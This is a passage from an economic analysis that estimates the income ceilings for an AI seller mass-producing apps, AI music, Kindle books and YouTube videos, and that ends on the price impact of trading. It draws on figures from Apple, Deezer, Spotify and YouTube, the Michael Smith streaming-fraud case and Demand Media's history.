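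A seller of 1,000 apps that each did as well as InfoDrizzle every year would net $500,000 a year. If the true median is zero, 1,000 median apps would make nothing but would still cost money to build and maintain.

An app that took one ten-thousandth of the 2025 spending on apps other than games would be a hit, grossing $8.6 million a year. After a 30 percent commission, the seller would keep $6.0 million, twelve times what the seller's other 999 apps make together. If one new app in 10,000 becomes such a hit, sellers of 1,000 apps would earn an average of $600,000 a year from hits. But about 90 percent of them would have no hit, so the average is a poor guide to what any one seller would earn.

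Releasing more apps improves a seller's odds of a hit, up to a point. At the pace of early 2026, other sellers release about 1.12 million apps a year. At one hit per 10,000 apps, that makes 112 hits. If attention limits the number of hits, the total stays at 112 however many apps there are. A seller who releases n apps as good as everyone else's then gets an average of 112 × n/(1,120,000 + n) hits. The table gives the average income from hits alone, after commission but before computing and other costs.

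| Seller's new apps in a year | Expected hits | Income from hits a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | $0.6 million |
| 100,000 | 9 | $55 million |
| 1.12 million | 56 | $336 million |
| 10 million | 101 | $603 million |

The ceiling in this example is $671 million a year. Going from 1.12 million apps to 10 million takes almost nine times the work but brings in less than twice the income, partly because the seller's new apps increasingly displace its own existing ones (cannibalization). The hit rate is invented, and a seller whose apps were much better than average would earn more than the table shows. Total spending would also grow if a new kind of app persuaded people to spend more. But if attention is limited, income levels off whatever the exact hit rate is.

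### Review, duplicates and commission

Apple checks every app before it goes on sale and rejects spam and copies of other apps. In 2024 it rejected more than 320,000 submissions as spam, copies or misleading, according to *The App Store is booming again, and AI may be why*. This rule is probably the most important platform cap for an AI seller, because the cheapest way to reach 1,000 apps is to make small variations on one, which the rule excludes. Distinct apps cost more, since each needs its own idea, design and testing.

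Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* lists 9.1 million submissions reviewed and 2.1 million rejected, or 23 percent. Most of the 9.1 million must be updates and repeated attempts, since Sensor Tower counted only about 600,000 new apps that year. Some news reports mistakenly call Sensor Tower's new-app numbers "submissions".

App review could also slow a seller down, because a person checks every submission. 9to5Mac's *App Store sees 84% surge in new apps* reports that Apple says it handles more than 200,000 submissions a week, 90 percent within 48 hours. The Next Web's *Vibe coding is flooding Apple’s App Store, and Apple is fighting back* reports waits of up to 30 days, which Apple disputes. By Apple's figures, a seller submitting 100,000 apps a year would add about 1 percent to the reviewers' work, so review capacity would start to matter only for a seller submitting millions.

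Stores can also remove apps after approving them. Apple has removed or blocked updates to tools such as Replit and Anything, which let people build software on an iPhone, because the code these tools generate can change what the approved app does. Google Play removes substantially more apps than the other marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied. A seller with thousands of apps therefore can't count on keeping all of them on sale.

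Apple's standard commission is 15 to 30 percent, according to *'Vibecoded' apps flooding the app store*, a forum thread containing a machine-written summary of the New York Times article. The commission lowers sellers' net income but doesn't limit how much they may sell. If a niche grosses $10 million a year, its sellers keep $7 million to $8.5 million before other costs.

### Customers who build their own

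Cheap code may also let customers make their own software instead of buying it. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, argue that organizations could increasingly do this with AI coding agents, much as some clients already use AI for small freelance tasks. A customer needs to build only the features it uses. For example, a department that only records, trims and shares screen videos needs a tool that does those three things.

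Building a tool is cheaper than buying one when the purchase price exceeds the cost of making, checking, hosting and maintaining the tool, plus the expected cost of its failures. Suppose 20 employees use a screen recorder at $30 each a month, or $7,200 a year. If building and running a replacement would cost $5,000 in the first year, the seller has to charge less than about $21 per employee a month to keep a customer who cares only about cost. The lower price would reduce the seller's income even if no customer built a replacement. Convenience, support and trust let the seller charge more, but their value is hard to estimate.

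The strongest evidence for the argument is a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey from May and June 2026, with 1,719 responses, in which 32 percent reported that their organization had passed up at least one product or feature because its own staff could make a substitute with coding agents. The survey didn't measure how much money the decisions involved or whether the substitutes worked. In a survey by the programming site Stack Overflow, 18.6 percent of developers who build in-house tools said they were replacing paid vendors. Most were writing small scripts or tools for their own team.

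In national statistics, by contrast, purchased packaged software rose from 46.3 percent of US software investment in 2022 to 49.6 percent in 2025, while the share that firms built for themselves fell slightly. Malo and colleagues note that these statistics value in-house software by what developers are paid, so they miss extra tools built by the same staff. The data also end before McKinsey's survey began. The two findings are compatible, because if 32 percent of firms each skipped purchases worth 1 percent of their software budget, total spending would fall by only about 0.3 percent.

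Malo and colleagues also examined Craft, an open-source project that aimed to recreate 12 well-known programs, including Photoshop and Excel. Its contributors and their AI agents produced 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days, but the programs' median rating in the project's own plans is only 50 percent ready for real work. Large products therefore seem safe from this kind of copying for now. Malo and colleagues expect narrow tools, such as those for merging PDF files, to be the first that become cheaper to build than to buy. These tools are also among the easiest apps for an AI seller to produce in bulk.

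The evidence is about organizations, but most App Store customers are individuals. Someone who pays $3 a month for an app has little reason to spend an evening building and testing a replacement. These customers are more likely to supply themselves by asking a general AI assistant to do the app's job. Malo and colleagues describe this possibility but have no data on how often it happens.

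## Royalties from music streaming and Kindle Unlimited

Unlike app developers, musicians on Spotify and authors with books in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's e-book subscription, can't set their own prices. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, and the service pays them from a shared pool according to how much people play or read their work. A seller could earn nearly the whole pool only by attracting nearly all the listening or reading.

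### How the pool divides money

Let F be the fund for a year, X the use of everyone else's work and x the use of one seller's work, both in the same units, such as millions of streams or pages. The seller's income is

income = F·x/(X + x)

Suppose the fund is $100 million and other sellers' work accounts for 99 units of use. The table shows what the service would pay the seller, after taking its own share of subscribers' money but before the seller's costs.

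| Seller's units of use | Share of all use | Payment per unit | Income a year | Gain from one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | $1,000,000 | $1.0 million | $980,000 |
| 99 | 50% | $505,000 | $50.0 million | $251,000 |
| 990 | 91% | $92,000 | $90.9 million | $8,300 |

Going from 1 unit to 99 multiplies the seller's income by 50. Ten times as much use again doesn't even double it.

Subscribers still pay the same fee, but the payment per unit falls, including for units the seller already had, because the same fund now covers more units. Marginal income is exactly FX/(X + x)², which equals the payment per unit times the other sellers' share of use, as in an ordinary market where the price elasticity of demand is 1.

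The fund grows when the service gains subscribers, raises its fee or sells more advertising. Suppose a new subscriber adds $100 a year to it. If that person listens to the same mix as everyone else, a seller with 1 percent of use gains $1. If the person listens an average amount but plays only that seller's music, the seller gains the full $100, because the fund and total use grow by the same proportion and the payment per play stays the same. AI music that attracted new subscribers could therefore raise its seller's ceiling, while music that existing subscribers play instead of something else only moves money between sellers.

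### Half of the uploads, a few percent of the listening

Spotify paid the music industry more than $11 billion in 2025, which it says is more than any other music retailer paid. According to Hellman (2026), in *From $11B in 2025 Payouts to What We’re Building for Artists*, payouts grew more than 10 percent from 2024, and independent artists and labels received half of the total. The money goes to rights holders such as labels, distributors and publishers, so musicians may receive much less. Songwriters and recording artists are paid separately, but treating the total as one pool is close enough for a rough ceiling.

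In the formula, x stands for listening, and uploading more songs doesn't increase it unless somebody plays them. The best evidence on how far uploads and listening can diverge comes from Deezer, a French streaming service that has used a tool to detect AI-made music since January 2025. Deezer was then receiving about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés*. By June 2026 it was receiving about 90,000 a day.

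| Date | AI tracks delivered a day | Share of new tracks | Share of all streams | Share of those streams that were fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | about 20,000 | 18% | not given | not given |
| September 2025 | over 30,000 | 28% | about 0.5% | up to 70% |
| April 2026 | about 75,000 | 44% | under 3% | a majority |
| June 2026 | about 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 1–3% | up to 85% (2025 figure) |

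All the figures come from Deezer. The first row is from an article by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, and the second is from Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer*. The April 2026 figures are from Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026), and the June figures are from Deezer (2026).

AI accounts for nearly all the growth in uploads. The April figures imply that Deezer received about 91,000 non-AI tracks a day in 2025 and about 95,000 a year later, while AI tracks almost quadrupled. Listening to AI music has also grown, but from almost nothing. If 85 percent of streams of AI tracks are still fraudulent, genuine plays of those tracks make up between 0.15 and 0.45 percent of all listening on Deezer.

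Comparing AI's share of uploads with its share of listening exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because uploads are all new while people also listen to decades of older music. New tracks by humans would also have a smaller share of listening than of uploads. AI's share of streams of recent releases would be a fairer measure, but Deezer doesn't publish it.

More seriously, Deezer itself holds down listening to AI music. It keeps AI tracks out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, and says this is why they get so few streams. In a 2025 survey Deezer commissioned from the polling firm Ipsos, 97 percent of people couldn't tell two AI songs from a real one. The low share may therefore partly reflect how seldom listeners come across AI music, and it might be higher on a service that recommended AI tracks freely.

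*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57 percent of more than 53,000 people who switched to Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one AI track in their playlists. They may still have listened to very little AI music. If everyone had 1,000 saved tracks and one track in 1,200 were AI-made, scattered at random, about 57 percent of people would have at least one. Some of the matches may also be mistakes, since Deezer says its tool wrongly flags fewer than one human-made track in 10,000, which could still affect up to a tenth of 1,000-track libraries.

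Some listeners also don't want music they know is AI-generated. In the 2026 edition of the survey, 41 percent of streaming users said they would like to filter it out, but 61 percent said they would listen at least once out of curiosity, down 5 percentage points from a year earlier. These answers are a weak guide to behaviour, given that 74 percent of users believed they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists.

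### What AI music could earn

If AI music had the same share of genuine listening on Spotify as on Deezer, and one seller made all of it, that seller would receive between $17 million and $50 million a year from Spotify's $11 billion, before distributors' fees and its own costs. The share on Spotify may well be different, because the two services have different recommendation rules. If AI music had 3 percent of listening on Spotify, all of it genuine, the seller would receive $330 million.

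The royalties look small relative to the number of tracks. At June's rate, distributors deliver about 33 million AI tracks a year to Deezer. If Spotify received the same tracks and all of the $17 million to $50 million went to the latest year's releases, each track would earn an average of between 50 cents and $1.50. As with apps, a few tracks probably earn most of the money and a typical one earns nothing.

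A study by CISAC, a confederation of authors' societies, and the consulting firm PMP Strategy is much more alarming for musicians. It estimates that nearly 25 percent of creators' revenues will be at risk by 2028, according to Deezer, which took part in the study. Genuine listening to AI music would have to grow enormously for streaming royalties to shift on that scale. That could happen if streaming services promoted AI music, but so far most are moving in the other direction.

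Since 2024, Spotify has paid recording royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months. The money that other tracks would have earned goes to tracks above the threshold, so the size of the fund doesn't change. At 0.3 cents a stream, a track just below the threshold loses about $3 a year. That hardly matters to someone with ten songs, but a seller with a million such tracks would lose about $3 million a year. Spotify also said in September 2025 that it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in 12 months. That is over five times the 13.4 million AI tracks that Deezer detected in all of 2025, so the removals probably include a lot of spam that AI didn't make.

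Deezer has stricter rules for AI music. In July 2026 it announced that it would take down AI tracks used for streaming fraud and those that nobody has streamed for at least six months. TIDAL, another streaming service, set out a policy in June to label fully AI-generated music and exclude it from royalties, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI*. Under that policy, sellers of such music earn no royalties on TIDAL, however many people listen.

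### The Michael Smith case

Because the pool pays for recorded plays, anyone who can fake plays can also earn money from it. The law firm Venable (2026) describes streaming services as especially vulnerable for this reason. On Deezer, 8 percent of all streams in 2025 were fraudulent. Most of that fraud can't have involved AI tracks. Even if they drew 3 percent of streams and 85 percent of those were fake, they would account for only about 2.6 of the 8 percentage points.

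The best-documented example is Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), alleges that between 2017 and 2024 he used automated accounts to play songs he owned and collected the royalties. From 2018 he obtained hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs through the chief executive of an AI music company, and the accounts played them billions of times.

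Smith's own emails give an unusually clear record of the income. All the amounts are royalties before his costs.

| Date | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | $3,307 a day, or $1.2 million a year | Smith's estimate, from 661,440 streams a day at half a cent each |
| June 2019 | about $110,000 a month, or $1.3 million a year | Smith's report to two partners |
| 2019 to February 2024 | $12 million in total | Smith's claim, for more than 4 billion streams |

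The 2017 estimate predates the AI songs, so it doesn't show what those songs earned each day. The figures in the last row work out to about $2.4 million a year and 0.3 cents a stream. The indictment alleges more than $10 million in total, but by sentencing prosecutors put the figure at about $8 million.

Smith still drew a very small share of the royalty pool. His $2.4 million a year, which came from several services, equals about 0.02 percent of what Spotify alone paid out in 2025. He was in effect a price taker, so the size of the pool didn't limit him. But his play counts could look absurd within one part of a service. WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026) repeats the prosecutors' comparison for April 2023, when Smith's music had 81 million streams from YouTube Music family plans and Taylor Swift's entire catalogue had 9.3 million.

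Companies noticed signs of abuse early but took years to stop Smith. In March 2018 a distributor told him that one of his songs fitted the usual pattern of streaming abuse. That October it said that several stores had reported abuse and that it planned to remove his releases. A streaming service reached the same conclusion in March 2019. In March and April 2023 the Mechanical Licensing Collective, a nonprofit that collects certain songwriting royalties in the United States, halted its payments to Smith and confronted him, but he denied everything.

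Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and on 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had asked for 46 months, MusicRadar's *I betrayed the music community I care so much about* reports. He must also serve two years of supervised release and repay almost $8.1 million, roughly all that prosecutors say he took. He had already spent some of that money on the scheme, including $1.3 million for debit cards that paid for accounts, and in 2019 his two partners were each getting 10 percent. After repayment, he would have lost money on the fraud.

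The case is weak evidence of what AI music can earn from real listeners, because the songs had hardly any. Smith's income depended on the fake plays and came out of other musicians' royalties.

### Kindle Unlimited

Kindle Unlimited pays for pages read much as Spotify pays for streams. Authors who enrol an e-book agree not to sell it digitally anywhere else, and Amazon pays them from a fund whose size it announces each month. In 2024 the fund was a little over $50 million a month, and authors received roughly 0.4 to 0.5 cents for each page a subscriber read. Both figures change every month, so they are only a rough guide, and neither subtracts authors' costs, such as editing and advertising.

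If the fund is about $55 million a month and pays about 0.45 cents a page, it totals $660 million a year and subscribers read about 12 billion pages a month. If one seller's books added another 12 billion pages a month and the fund stayed the same, that seller would get half of it, or $330 million a year, and the rate would fall to about 0.23 cents for everyone. But subscribers would have to double their reading, adding the equivalent of 40 million 300-page novels a month. They would be more likely to read the seller's books in place of others. In that case, total pages and the rate per page stay the same, and the seller's gain comes entirely from other authors.

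The fund can grow, however. When Amazon began paying by the page in July 2015, the fund was about $11.5 million a month and the rate was almost 0.6 cents a page. By 2024 the fund had grown more than fourfold, while the rate had fallen by only about a quarter. Amazon seems to have raised the fund roughly in line with the number of pages read, so the total is less fixed than the formula implies. It could stop at any time, and it would have little reason to pay more for many AI books that brought in no new subscribers.

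Since September 2023, Amazon has also limited each account to three new titles a day, or 1,095 a year. That is far more than any human author could write, but only about one title a year for each copy of an AI system running a thousand copies. If each title had 300 pages and 100 subscribers read it to the end, the year's 1,095 titles would earn about $148,000 in total. A single 300-page novel read to the end 110,000 times would earn about the same. Earning 1 percent of the fund, or $6.6 million a year, would require about 4,500 complete readings of each of the 1,095 titles a year.

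## Advertising income from websites and video channels

Most websites and video channels cost their audience nothing, because advertisers pay for them. An advertiser pays to be seen, so a video that nobody watches earns nothing, however cheaply AI made it. A channel's income depends on how many views it gets, how many ads go with each view, what advertisers pay per thousand ad views, and how much of that money the platform keeps. In symbols,

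net income = V·a·(P/1000)·s − C

where V is the number of views in a year, a is the average number of ads per view, P is the price of a thousand ad views, s is the channel's share of the money and C is the cost of making the content.

### What a channel earns

YouTube gives channels 55 percent of the ad income from ordinary videos. Ad prices vary with the subject and the viewer's country, and most public figures for a channel's income are estimates by outside trackers. Kapwing, a video-editing company, studied AI-made channels in its *AI Slop Report*, using data from October 2025. The report's income figures are the midpoints of ranges from the tracker Social Blade and work out to about $2 per thousand views.

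At that rate, a channel with 100 million views a year receives $200,000. If this is 55 percent of what advertisers paid, they paid about $364,000 and YouTube kept $164,000. If half the views came with an ad, they paid about $7.30 per thousand ad views. A channel that published 300 videos, each costing $100 in computing and checking, would have a net income of $170,000.

The $2 rate is too high for Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos. YouTube said in 2025 that Shorts averaged more than 200 billion views a day, or about 73 trillion a year. At $2 per thousand views, channels would have earned $146 billion, but YouTube's entire ad revenue that year was about $40 billion. YouTube pools the ad revenue from Shorts, and channels keep 45 percent of the share allocated to them. Even if all of YouTube's ad revenue had come from Shorts, channels would have averaged about 25 cents per thousand views.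 The true average must be lower, since ordinary videos bring in much of the revenue.

| Kind of video | Channel's income per 1,000 views | Income from 100 million views | Views needed for $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary video, at the tracker's rate | $2.00 | $200,000 | 500 billion |
| Short, at the highest possible average | $0.25 | $25,000 | 4 trillion |

The incomes in the table are what the channel receives, before its own costs. Four trillion views would be between 5 and 6 percent of all Shorts viewing. For ordinary videos, if channels received 55 percent of YouTube's $40 billion, they shared $22 billion, and $1 billion would be 4.5 percent of that. Either way, a seller would need about a twentieth of what YouTube pays out from advertising in all languages and on all subjects. A single niche, such as animal videos for Korean viewers, accounts for only a small part of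 the total payout.

### Limited hours and limited budgets

People's time and advertisers' money limit advertising income. Time spent on media can still grow a little. In Axios' *Ad market reaches its highest share of GDP* (2026), the analyst Brian Wieser notes that AI-powered recommendations keep people on platforms for longer. But exchange4media's *Global ad revenue to grow 8.9% by end of 2026* (2026) reports that the advertising group WPP Media expects growth in social media advertising to slow from 2027, partly because users' engagement is levelling off.

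WPP Media's *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026) puts world advertising revenue at $1.3 trillion in 2026, excluding US political ads. The research firm WARC forecasts $1.34 trillion, as Advertising.gr's *Παγκόσµια διαφηµιστική δαπάνη* reports. The advertising group Dentsu has a lower forecast of $1.16 trillion for 2027, reported in Sostav's *Dentsu повысила прогноз роста мирового рекламного рынка до 6,5%*. That implies about $1.09 trillion for 2026.

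Most of this money goes to a few companies. The three largest sellers of advertising outside China are Alphabet (which owns Google and YouTube), Meta and Amazon. By WPP Media's count, they take 57.6 percent of it, up from 43.8 percent five years ago. The 25 largest sellers take about three quarters. The Brand Berries' *Global Ad Market Prospects Upgraded To 8.9%* (2025) reports that WARC put the same three companies' 2025 advertising revenue at $556.6 billion, or 56.1 percent of the market outside China. The platforms pass some of the money on to others, as YouTube does when it pays channels, but they decide who gets it and on what terms.

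Axios reports that advertising grew at about the same rate as nominal GDP for decades, until the pandemic. Its share of GDP is still only about 1 percent, but that is the highest since WPP Media's records began in 1999. It took roughly a quarter of a century to pass the previous peak, set in 2000. WPP Media and Axios give reasons for the recent growth that include better measurement of what ads achieve, small firms that can now advertise online, Chinese exporters looking for customers abroad, and AI-related spending. They don't list a larger supply of videos and articles to put ads on.

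Advertising budgets may also be tightening. Sostav's *Бренды делают ставку на блогеров и ретейл-медиа* reports a survey of 739 advertising specialists by the consulting firm Ebiquity and two trade associations. In it, 37 percent expected to increase their media budgets in 2027, down from 46 percent a year earlier, and 22 percent planned cuts.

WARC's total comes to about $150 a year for each person in the world. To gross $1 billion a year, a seller would need all the advertising money spent on 6.7 million average people, including what now goes to television, search and billboards. Advertisers spend far more per person on Americans, so a seller would need fewer of them, but rivals also compete harder for their attention.

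The effect of adding ad space depends on which of the two limits applies, advertisers' budgets or viewers' time. Suppose advertisers spend $10 million a year to reach a group of people who see 2 billion ads a year, or $5 per thousand views. If a new seller shows the same people another billion ads and budgets don't change, the price falls to $3.33, the new seller grosses $3.3 million, and everyone else's income falls from $10 million to $6.7 million. But if the group has no more time to watch, the new seller can only take views from existing channels. Total views stay at 2 billion and the price stays at $5, so the seller's billion views gross $5 million that other channels used to earn.

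Cheaper ad space can attract new advertisers, as it did when small firms began to advertise online. If they spend enough, total spending rises even though the price per view falls. This is less likely when the extra views come from people whom advertisers already reach many times a day, because showing someone a tenth mattress ad leads to fewer sales than showing them the first.

### Demand Media

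Demand Media mass-produced web articles more than a decade before AI could write them. Its software identified what people were searching for and which topics would attract advertisers, and freelancers wrote short articles or made videos to match. In the second quarter of 2010, more than 10,000 freelancers produced over 5,700 items a day, according to the company's stock-market filing, which TheDomains (2010) reproduced. That is about 2 million a year. Many appeared on eHow, a site of practical instructions.

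socalTECH's *Demand Media Reports Profit* (2011) gives revenue of $252.9 million for 2010, before the company's costs, and a net loss of $5.3 million. The profit in the headline was for the fourth quarter only. The prospectus valued the company at $1.24 billion, according to Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media IPO prospectus values company at $1.24 billion* (2011). Soon after its shares began trading on 26 January 2011, the market valued it at more than $2 billion, as Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons* recounts.

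A month later, Google released Panda, a change to its search ranking that pushed down low-quality sites. Demand Media largely escaped the first round, but traffic to eHow fell sharply after a second one in April, according to Nieman Lab. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media posts $6.4-million loss in fourth quarter*, Panda demoted sites with repetitive content, and eHow had several articles on the same topics, including how to spot a fake Rolex.

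Estimates of the damage differed. The tracking firm Hitwise found that the share of people leaving Google for a Demand Media site fell by 40 percent between early January and mid-April (SEO Book, *Why Was Demand Media Torched by Google?*). Demand Media said outside estimates were significantly overstated (Search Engine Land, *Google Panda Update Costs Demand Media $6.4 Million In 4th Quarter?*). It reported a 20 percent fall in visits from search and a 12 percent fall in eHow's page views. Its shares had still lost nearly 69 percent of their value by November (Fortune, 2011).

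Google's decision quickly reduced traffic and the share price, but revenue took longer to fall. *Demand Media sees record revenue and page views* reports total revenue of $324.9 million for 2011, up 28 percent. About half of that came from selling domain names, a business Demand Media later split off. The company's *Form 10-K* for 2015, its annual report to US regulators, excludes the domain business and puts revenue at $164 million in 2011 and $208 million in 2012. Even in 2012, the rest of the company made an operating loss of $3.3 million. If the writing had cost nothing, it would probably have made a profit, since it wrote off $32 million that year for past content and acquisitions, but it wouldn't have attracted more readers.

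Google's changes in 2013 reduced the company's visits more than all the earlier changes had. By September, eHow had 46.3 million US visitors a month, down from 70.5 million in March 2011. The figures below cover all of the company's content, and revenue is before costs.

| Year | Visits | Revenue per 1,000 visits | Content revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 4.03 billion | $48.39 | $195 million |
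| 2014 | 4.00 billion | $34.22 | $137 million |
| 2015 | 3.37 billion | $21.87 | $74 million |

Over these two years, visits fell by 16 percent and revenue per visit fell by 55 percent. Demand Media attributed the drop in revenue per visit to lower prices per click across the industry, fewer ads on some of its pages, and visitors moving to phones, where ads are cheaper. Losing search visitors may also have lowered the average, because someone who has just searched for a way to fix a boiler is worth more to advertisers than someone browsing. The figures show that a publisher can lose most of its income while keeping most of its audience, but they don't isolate the effect of extra ad space on prices.

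Demand Media depended heavily on Google. About half of eHow's traffic in 2013 came from Google searches, and Google's advertising and content deals supplied 34 percent of the whole company's revenue. Readers' interests also limited eHow's growth. In its *Form 10-K* for 2013, Demand Media acknowledged that eHow already had so much content that new topics with the same broad appeal had become difficult to find. More writers, or AI, wouldn't have solved that problem.

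### AI-made video channels

The nearest modern equivalent is the AI-made video channel. Kapwing checked the 100 top trending YouTube channels in every country, about 15,000 in all, and classed 278 as "AI slop", its term for careless, mass-produced AI content. Those channels had 63 billion views and an estimated income of $117 million a year, according to Daily Dot's *Make it stop*. That averages about $420,000 per channel before costs, but trending channels are the successful ones, so a typical AI channel must earn far less.

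The $117 million is probably too high even for these channels. Social Blade estimates earnings from view counts, without data on whether YouTube pays a channel at all. At least some of the channels also specialize in Shorts. If all 63 billion views had been of Shorts, the channels would have received at most about $16 million at the average rate. Actual earnings were probably between the two figures, and both are tiny compared with the $1.3 trillion world advertising market. To earn $1 billion a year at $2 per thousand views, one seller would need about eight times as many views every year as all 278 channels have received in total.

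Channels with more videos didn't reliably earn more. Bandar Apna Dost, an Indian channel about a realistic monkey, had the most views, with 2.07 billion from over 500 videos, and Kapwing estimated its income at $4.25 million a year. Three Minutes Wisdom, a South Korean channel that shows pets defeating wild animals, had 2.02 billion views from only 140 videos and an estimated income of $4.04 million a year.

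AI-made videos seem to get much more attention on YouTube than AI-made music gets on Deezer. When Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and scrolled through the first 500 Shorts, 104 were AI-generated. Daily Dot reported this in a headline as 20 percent of all YouTube videos, but one account isn't enough to establish that. A user with a viewing history might also see far fewer. Unlike Deezer, YouTube evidently recommends AI-made work, which may explain much of the difference.

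DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes what looks like an attempt to multiply one product across many channels. The lab, which studies disinformation, found 26 channels that used AI scripts and voices to mix real news, mainly about the war in Ukraine, with invented events. Some posted nearly identical videos. Together the channels had over 1.8 billion views, but one channel accounted for more than a billion, and the smallest had 13 subscribers. At $2 per thousand views, the whole network would have earned about $3.6 million in its lifetime. Ads ran on the channels' videos, but DFRLab couldn't tell whether the channels received any of the ad money.

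A channel can earn money from sources other than the ads YouTube sells. The advisory firm Madison and Wall forecasts that brands will spend $116 billion on creators in 2026, Sostav reports. Sponsors often pay for followers' trust in a creator, which an anonymous AI channel may not have. Three Minutes Wisdom appears to earn some money from a link to an online shop.

### YouTube's payment rules

A channel needs at least 1,000 subscribers before YouTube shares ad income with it, and mass-produced or repetitive videos don't qualify for payment. YouTube reworded the second rule in July 2025 and now calls such videos "inauthentic content". The rule allows the use of AI. YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, told Wired that being 75 percent AI-generated rather than 5 percent makes a video neither better nor worse. Like Apple's rule against copied apps, YouTube's rule excludes small variations on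 one product.

YouTube can also delete channels under its separate rules on spam and deception. In January 2026 it removed 16 large AI channels or their videos, according to OutlierKit, although the company's own breakdown adds up to 17. The channels had 4.7 billion lifetime views and an estimated ad income of $9.8 million a year, though the estimate did not come from YouTube. They accounted for at most about 7 percent of the views of the channels that Kapwing counted.

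Enforcement has been selective so far. In DFRLab's network, 23 of the 26 channels were still active in late March, and similar new ones had appeared during the lab's investigation. A seller with many similar channels still takes a large risk, because the rule that disqualifies one would probably disqualify the rest. As with eHow, the income could disappear even if just as many people wanted to watch.

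### Search answers that replace the visit

AI has made articles as cheap to produce as videos. By May 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had found more than 1,200 sites that AI wrote with little human oversight. Their income is harder to estimate than a YouTube channel's, because websites don't display how many visitors they get.

Google's AI search summaries, which Fiverr blames for some of its lost visitors, affect publishers too. The Pew Research Center followed the Google searches of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary result 8 percent of the time when an AI summary appeared, and 15 percent when none did. They clicked on a link inside the summary only 1 percent of the time. Part of the gap may come from the kinds of questions that trigger summaries, since people who want one simple fact have less reason to click anyway.

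Summaries appeared in about 18 percent of those searches. If they caused the whole difference in clicks, they reduced clicks on ordinary results by about 8 percent overall. If they appeared in every search, the loss would be 47 percent. That loss would cut the gross income of a site with 10 million search visits a year from about $219,000 to $117,000, assuming it earned as much per visit as Demand Media did in 2015. Sites like eHow are especially exposed, because a summary can often answer a how-to question completely.

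Advertisers still want to reach the people who ask these questions, but they can now place their ads next to the AI's answer. WPP Media expects advertising in AI-generated search results to grow from $5.1 billion in 2026 to more than $100 billion by 2030. That money goes first to the companies that run the search services, and a website whose articles supplied the answer gets some of it only if those companies agree to share.

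## Trading profits and the depth of financial markets

A trader on a stock exchange doesn't need to build an audience, as a website does, because someone is nearly always willing to buy or sell at some price. An AI system that can predict which shares will rise can therefore scale up by buying more of them, but its own orders push the price up, so each further purchase earns less than the one before. Unless stated otherwise, the trading profits below are gross, meaning that they account for this effect on the price but not for trading fees or the cost of data and computing.

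### How an order moves the price

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a list of traders' offers to buy or sell, with the price and quantity of each. Someone who wants shares immediately takes the cheapest offers first, then more expensive ones. Market depth originally meant the quantity on offer near the current price.

In this invented order book, a trader expects the price to reach $50.15 soon, 0.3 percent above the cheapest offer.

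| Price of offer | Shares offered | Shares bought, including cheaper offers | Expected profit on the whole order |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50.00 | 400 | 400 | $60 |
| $50.05 | 600 | 1,000 | $120 |
| $50.10 | 1,000 | 2,000 | $170 |
| $50.20 | 2,000 | 4,000 | $70 |

The best order is 2,000 shares. The next 2,000 cost more than the trader expects them to be worth, and lose $100.

Large traders avoid emptying the book in this way by splitting an order into many small ones and spreading them over hours or days, so that new offers can arrive in between. Each small order still moves the price a little, and according to *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011), these price movements soon become the main cost as the total grows. Researchers call the series of small orders a metaorder, and the price change between its first and last trade its price impact.

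### The square-root law

On average, price impact follows a simple formula, known as the square-root law:

impact = c·√(Q/V)

Here Q is the size of the metaorder, V is the market's daily trading volume, and c is roughly the daily volatility, the typical size of a day's price change. An order four times as large moves the price twice as far. If a stock's price typically changes by 2 percent a day, buying 1 percent of its daily volume raises the price by about 0.2 percent.

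The most thorough test uses eight years of Tokyo Stock Exchange records that identify the trader behind each order. In *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) treated a trader's consecutive orders in the same direction as one metaorder and measured the law's exponent for every frequently traded stock. The exponent would be 0.5 if the law were exact. The average over 2,299 measurements was 0.489, or 0.500 after they corrected a small statistical bias. The variation between stocks was about what chance would produce. The average for 1,293 individual traders was 0.493, so the law seems to hold whatever strategy a trader uses.

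Evidence from other markets is less complete. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, found that a square root fitted trading in Apple shares better than a straight line or a logarithm, but he had to guess from anonymous data which trades belonged together. *Order flow and price formation* (2021), a review, describes an earlier study in which a logarithmic formula worked better. *Co-impact* (2018) found that the square-root law held fairly well for orders between 0.1 and 10 percent of daily volume, and less well outside that range.

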